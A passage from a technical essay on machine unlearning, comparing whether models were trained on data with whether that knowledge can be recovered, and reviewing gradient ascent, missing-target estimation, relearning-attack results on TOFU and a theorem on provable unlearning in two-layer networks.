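Kong and colleagues' logistic regression case, in which no forgery exists, shows that a trace of training data can be both easy to detect and easy to erase. The withdrawn example had moved the third weight, which the retained data could never have moved, so an inspector could detect its influence. The developer could erase that trace with a single edit by setting the weight back to its starting value, though this might not undo the example's effect on the other weights.

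### Training history and present content

Whether a company trained a model on some data in the past is a separate question from whether anyone can recover the knowledge from the model's current weights. The knowledge may or may not be recoverable, whether or not the company trained on the data.

| | Someone can recover the knowledge | Nobody can recover the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the data** | A phone number that gradient ascent has only suppressed | A measurement that did not affect where training ended |
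| **Not trained on the data** | A recipe that the model learned from a different manual | A random number that appeared nowhere in the training text |

A measurement used in training may be impossible to recover from the final weights. Suppose a classifier has one weight $w$, and training ends at the smallest weight for which $wx$ is at least 1 on every positive example. Two people contribute positive examples with measurements of 1 and 2. The final weight is 1, which the first person's measurement alone determines. The second person's measurement could have been 3 or 50 with the same result, so nobody can work it out from the weight. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, use a theory in which trained weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the examples, and the second person's example has a coefficient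 of zero in that sum.

Doubt about a model's row in the table is not evidence about its column. A forged log makes a model from the upper row look as if it belongs in the lower one, but the model's weights stay the same, so its column does too. Suppression changes the column, so a successful unlearning method moves a model from the upper left cell to the upper right. The model stays in the upper row because no method can change what a company did in the past.

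Whether information can be recovered from a model is connected to whether the model was trained on a particular source. A model would almost never produce a random nine-digit canary without having been trained on it, so recovering the number shows that somebody trained on it. Recovering a fact that many websites repeat shows very little about whether the model was trained on any one of them.

Weights can also provide evidence about the columns. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compare a model's weights before and after unlearning to predict how well it will resist relearning. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they estimate its importance to the forget set as

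$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},$$

where $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ measure how active the weight's input is on forget-set and retain-set text. They swap the two activities to get its importance to the retain set, $R_{ij}$. If $D$ holds the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the score is

$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

Unlearning strongly resists reversal by further training on retained text when it changed mainly the weights that matter to the forget set. The reasoning is that training changes a weight in proportion to how active its input is. If an input is inactive on retained text, training on that text cannot reverse a change to its weights.

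Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of knowledge that returned under attack was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance between old and new weights. Without the models that Chen and colleagues unlearned with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score hardly distinguishes gradient ascent from negative preference optimization or RMU, and an inspector needs the original weights to calculate it. A high score could also mean that the knowledge is still there but the attacker's data does not reach it. Even so, an inspector can learn something about what a model now contains from weights that do not reveal its training history.

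### The argument from missing targets

A defender of the inherency claim can stop inferring failed removal from unverifiability and still argue from the forging theorem. On this argument, training needs a loss that the developer can compute. By the theorem, the same weights can arise with or without the forget set, so no loss can single out a region of weight space where models have unlearned it. The developer can therefore only score behaviour. Suppression produces the right behaviour with a smaller change to the weights than removal, so training stops at suppression.

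In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) describe a problem they call missing targets. Gradient ascent should raise the loss on a forget-set example only to the value it would have in a model retrained without the forget set. The developer doesn't know that value, and it differs between examples, so any single stopping time undershoots some targets and overshoots others. With a strongly convex loss, ordinary training on the retain set leads to a unique retrained model. In a deep network, the loss and the data don't determine a single final model, which extends the problem because an example's target can also differ between retrained models.

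Sometimes the developer knows part of the target. If the forget set $F$ is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on new test data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* states this as a bound on the gap between the two accuracies:

$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 random examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. If retraining would give 90% accuracy on the forget set, a developer who reduces accuracy to zero has moved away from that target.

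Georgiev and colleagues estimate the missing targets for each example. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts how each training example affects the output on a given input. They then subtract the forget set's estimated effects from the original model's output to estimate the retrained model's output. The developer then trains the original model to match these estimates on the forget set and part of the retain set.

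In their image classifiers, this method came close to the predictions of retrained models with much less compute than retraining. When they used the retrained model's real outputs as targets, matching them took less than 5% of the compute used for retraining. These comparisons exclude the compute needed to fit the formula, which involved training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on CIFAR-10. That compute can be spread over many deletion requests. A faster approximation worked less well.

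Supplying the targets solves the problem for predictions, but not for knowledge that no longer affects them. Georgiev and colleagues infer from their results that weights close to the original weights can give nearly the same predictions as a retrained model, as one would expect from the argument about missing targets. This also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can match the oracle's outputs and still relearn faster.

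### Objectives that use retained data or simulate relearning

Adding retained data to the objective gives the developer more behaviour to score, but if the argument is right, suppression will still be enough. The results of Chen and colleagues' relearning tests on TOFU's fictitious authors mostly fit this prediction. They used a Llama model with one billion weights and measured how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce. They also tested a model trained only on the retain set, a comparison that many relearning tests lack.

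| Model | Before the attack | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the retain set only | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Training on retained data gave the first model no measurable knowledge of the forgotten authors, so the higher scores in the other rows must come from information that remained in those models. Part of the rise after gradient ascent could come from repairing general damage, because the same training also restored the model's performance on other material. But the first model was undamaged and still scored only 0.063, so repair alone cannot explain a score of 0.284.

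Gradient difference and RMU both use retained data, and neither removed the knowledge here. TOFU's facts, like the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's corrected experiment, come from fine-tuning. Gradient difference withstood the attack in that experiment, so facts taught by fine-tuning are evidently not always easy to remove.

An objective that simulates relearning is a harder test for the argument. A developer can run an attack on the current weights and penalise whatever it recovers, so suppression that the attack reverses no longer satisfies the loss. Nobody can read a model's training history from its weights, but the developer can test whether a stated attack recovers more from them than it would from a model that never held the knowledge. The weights that pass this test form a region of weight space.

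SAM does this with a single small change to the weights in place of a full attack. With $\mathcal{L}_u$ as the unlearning loss, which is low when the model appears to have forgotten, SAM looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}_u(\theta + v).$$

The inner maximization finds the change $v$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimization searches for weights at which even that change undoes little. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to slow relearning. Its method raises the loss on the forget set in smaller steps than it uses to train on the retain set, to keep the process stable.

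The results are mixed. In Xiao and colleagues' small tests, the attacker did only a few points better than guessing when SAM was combined with two other techniques. Lee and colleagues tested models unlearned with SAM and RepNoise against attacks of 40 and 500 training steps, and both deteriorated substantially under the longer attack. The attack trained on the forget set itself, but the oracle and Lee and colleagues' own method were more resistant to the same training.

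An optimiser may find weights that block the simulated attack but still allow a longer or different attack to recover the knowledge. The argument from missing targets therefore identifies a real danger, but its severity depends on how well the simulated attacks represent real ones.

The argument's premise holds under Deeb and Roger's strict definition. Suppose one method returns the weight 0.40 whatever the forgotten label was, and another returns 0.40 for a label of 1 and 0.41 for a label of 5. Only the first removes the label, but both return 0.40 when the label is 1, so no region of weight space corresponds to removal in this sense. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a developer can sometimes calculate an update that cancels the data's contribution without a loss that measures whether that contribution is gone.

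### Where gradient ascent provably works

Melamed and colleagues prove that a single gradient ascent step can do nearly this in some simple models. They consider classifiers with output $N(\theta, x)$ and labels $y$ of +1 or −1. Earlier researchers had shown that long training on data that such a model can fit perfectly brings the direction of the weights close to a solution of

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta N(\theta, x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad y_i N(\theta, x_i) \ge 1,$$

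with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every example whose score $y_iN(\theta,x_i)$ exceeds 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for separating the two classes by the widest margin. Each example adds its own term to the weights, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of that term.

Suppose a linear classifier has two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training leads to the weights (1, 1), with both coefficients equal to 1. To unlearn the first example, the developer takes an ascent step that subtracts exactly its term. With the exponential loss $e^{-yN}$, the gradient on that example has length $e^{-1}$, so the right step size is $e$, or about 2.72:

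$$(1, 1) - e\cdot e^{-1}\,(1, 0) = (0, 1).$$

Training on the second example alone would also have given (0, 1). If the first example's label had been −1, training would have ended at (−1, 1), and a step of the same size would again have given (0, 1), so nobody can infer the forgotten label from the final weights. This step achieves both removal and retrain equivalence. A longer step would reveal the label again, as in the one-weight example.

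The paper's success criterion allows for small errors through three parameters, (ε, δ, τ). Whichever example the developer removes, the new weights must have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ with some weights that nearly satisfy the KKT conditions for the remaining examples. The parameter ε limits the error in the sum, and δ limits how far an example with a nonzero coefficient may score above 1. They are unrelated to the ε and δ of certified unlearning. Melamed and colleagues call the criterion a necessary condition for successful unlearning, because a retrained model would also nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

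Their theorem for neural networks covers one hidden layer of $n$ units with fixed output weights, trained on $m$ examples until it nearly satisfies the KKT conditions. The inputs must have lengths close to 1 and be nearly orthogonal, with the inner product of any two no larger than $\epsilon_d/(4mn)$ in absolute value, where $\epsilon_d$ is at most 0.01. One ascent step of the right size then meets the criterion with

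$$\tau = \frac{82\,\epsilon_d}{m}$$

and with ε and δ only slightly larger than the original network's errors. For 100 examples, 100 units and $\epsilon_d = 0.01$, the cosine similarity is at least 0.99. Melamed and colleagues extend the result to several examples at once and show that, for data from two well-behaved clusters, the unlearned network still classifies new examples accurately.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* says earlier researchers proved that gradient ascent "systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks". As a claim about all such networks, this conflicts with the theorem, which applies to networks with at least as many weights as examples. Near-orthogonality also explains why the theorem is compatible with *Ascent Fails to Forget*, where gradient ascent fails because the forget and retain sets are correlated. The theorem is also compatible with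 the divergence that Yu and colleagues proved, which concerns many ascent steps after training in stages.

The theorem's assumptions are very far from the conditions in language models. In the example with 100 units, the inner product of two inputs can be at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$. Random inputs of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically have inner products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so meeting this limit by chance would take more than ten trillion dimensions. Documents that share words and subjects are far from orthogonal. The theorem also assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly and that the developer knows the right step size for the forgotten example. In an experiment with ten examples in 1,000 dimensions, using a step size far from the prescribed one made the result worse.

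Meeting the criterion also doesn't guarantee removal. In a two-layer network, several sets of weights can satisfy the KKT conditions for the same retained data, and the forgotten example may have influenced which set the network ends up near. For linear models, the widest-margin direction is unique and the proof bounds the distance from it, but a small remaining difference could still reveal the example to someone who reads the weights. Certified methods add noise to hide such differences.

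The theorem therefore shows that the inherency claim does not hold for every model trained by gradient descent. It is only weak evidence that gradient ascent could remove a fact that a language model learned from thousands of overlapping documents.

### Where the two sides still disagree

The remaining disagreements are about how language models store knowledge and what gradient steps can do to it. One is about why the best recent methods withstand relearning. Critics of the inherency claim can say that these methods have erased the facts, and its defenders can say that the attacks were too short or too narrow. A longer attack on both the unlearned model and a model pretrained without the facts would help decide. It would weaken the critics' case if the unlearned model kept recovering the facts much sooner, and the defenders' case if both models relearned at the same rate under long and varied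 attacks. Such a test is practical for small models like Lee and colleagues' language models, which had 100 million weights.

They also disagree about whether knowledge in a language model is separable enough for gradients to remove it. An experimenter could teach a network facts whose gradients overlap to different degrees with those of retained data, then try to remove the facts by gradient ascent, using the best possible step size. If removal still worked at the overlap found in ordinary text, defenders could no longer blame entanglement. If removal failed even at much lower overlap, Melamed and colleagues' theorem would have little bearing on language models.

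Another dispute is whether a developer has to damage the weights before training can remove anything. In Lee and colleagues' language experiments, resistance to relearning and the compute needed to repair the model both rose roughly in line with how much of the old weights they destroyed. People who think damage is necessary can argue that real removal requires this destruction and repair. Their view would be much weaker if someone started from undamaged weights, used only gradient steps, and made a model as slow to relearn pretrained knowledge as one trained on filtered data. Repeated failures to do this with stronger training objectives would make their view more plausible for language models, but could not prove it.
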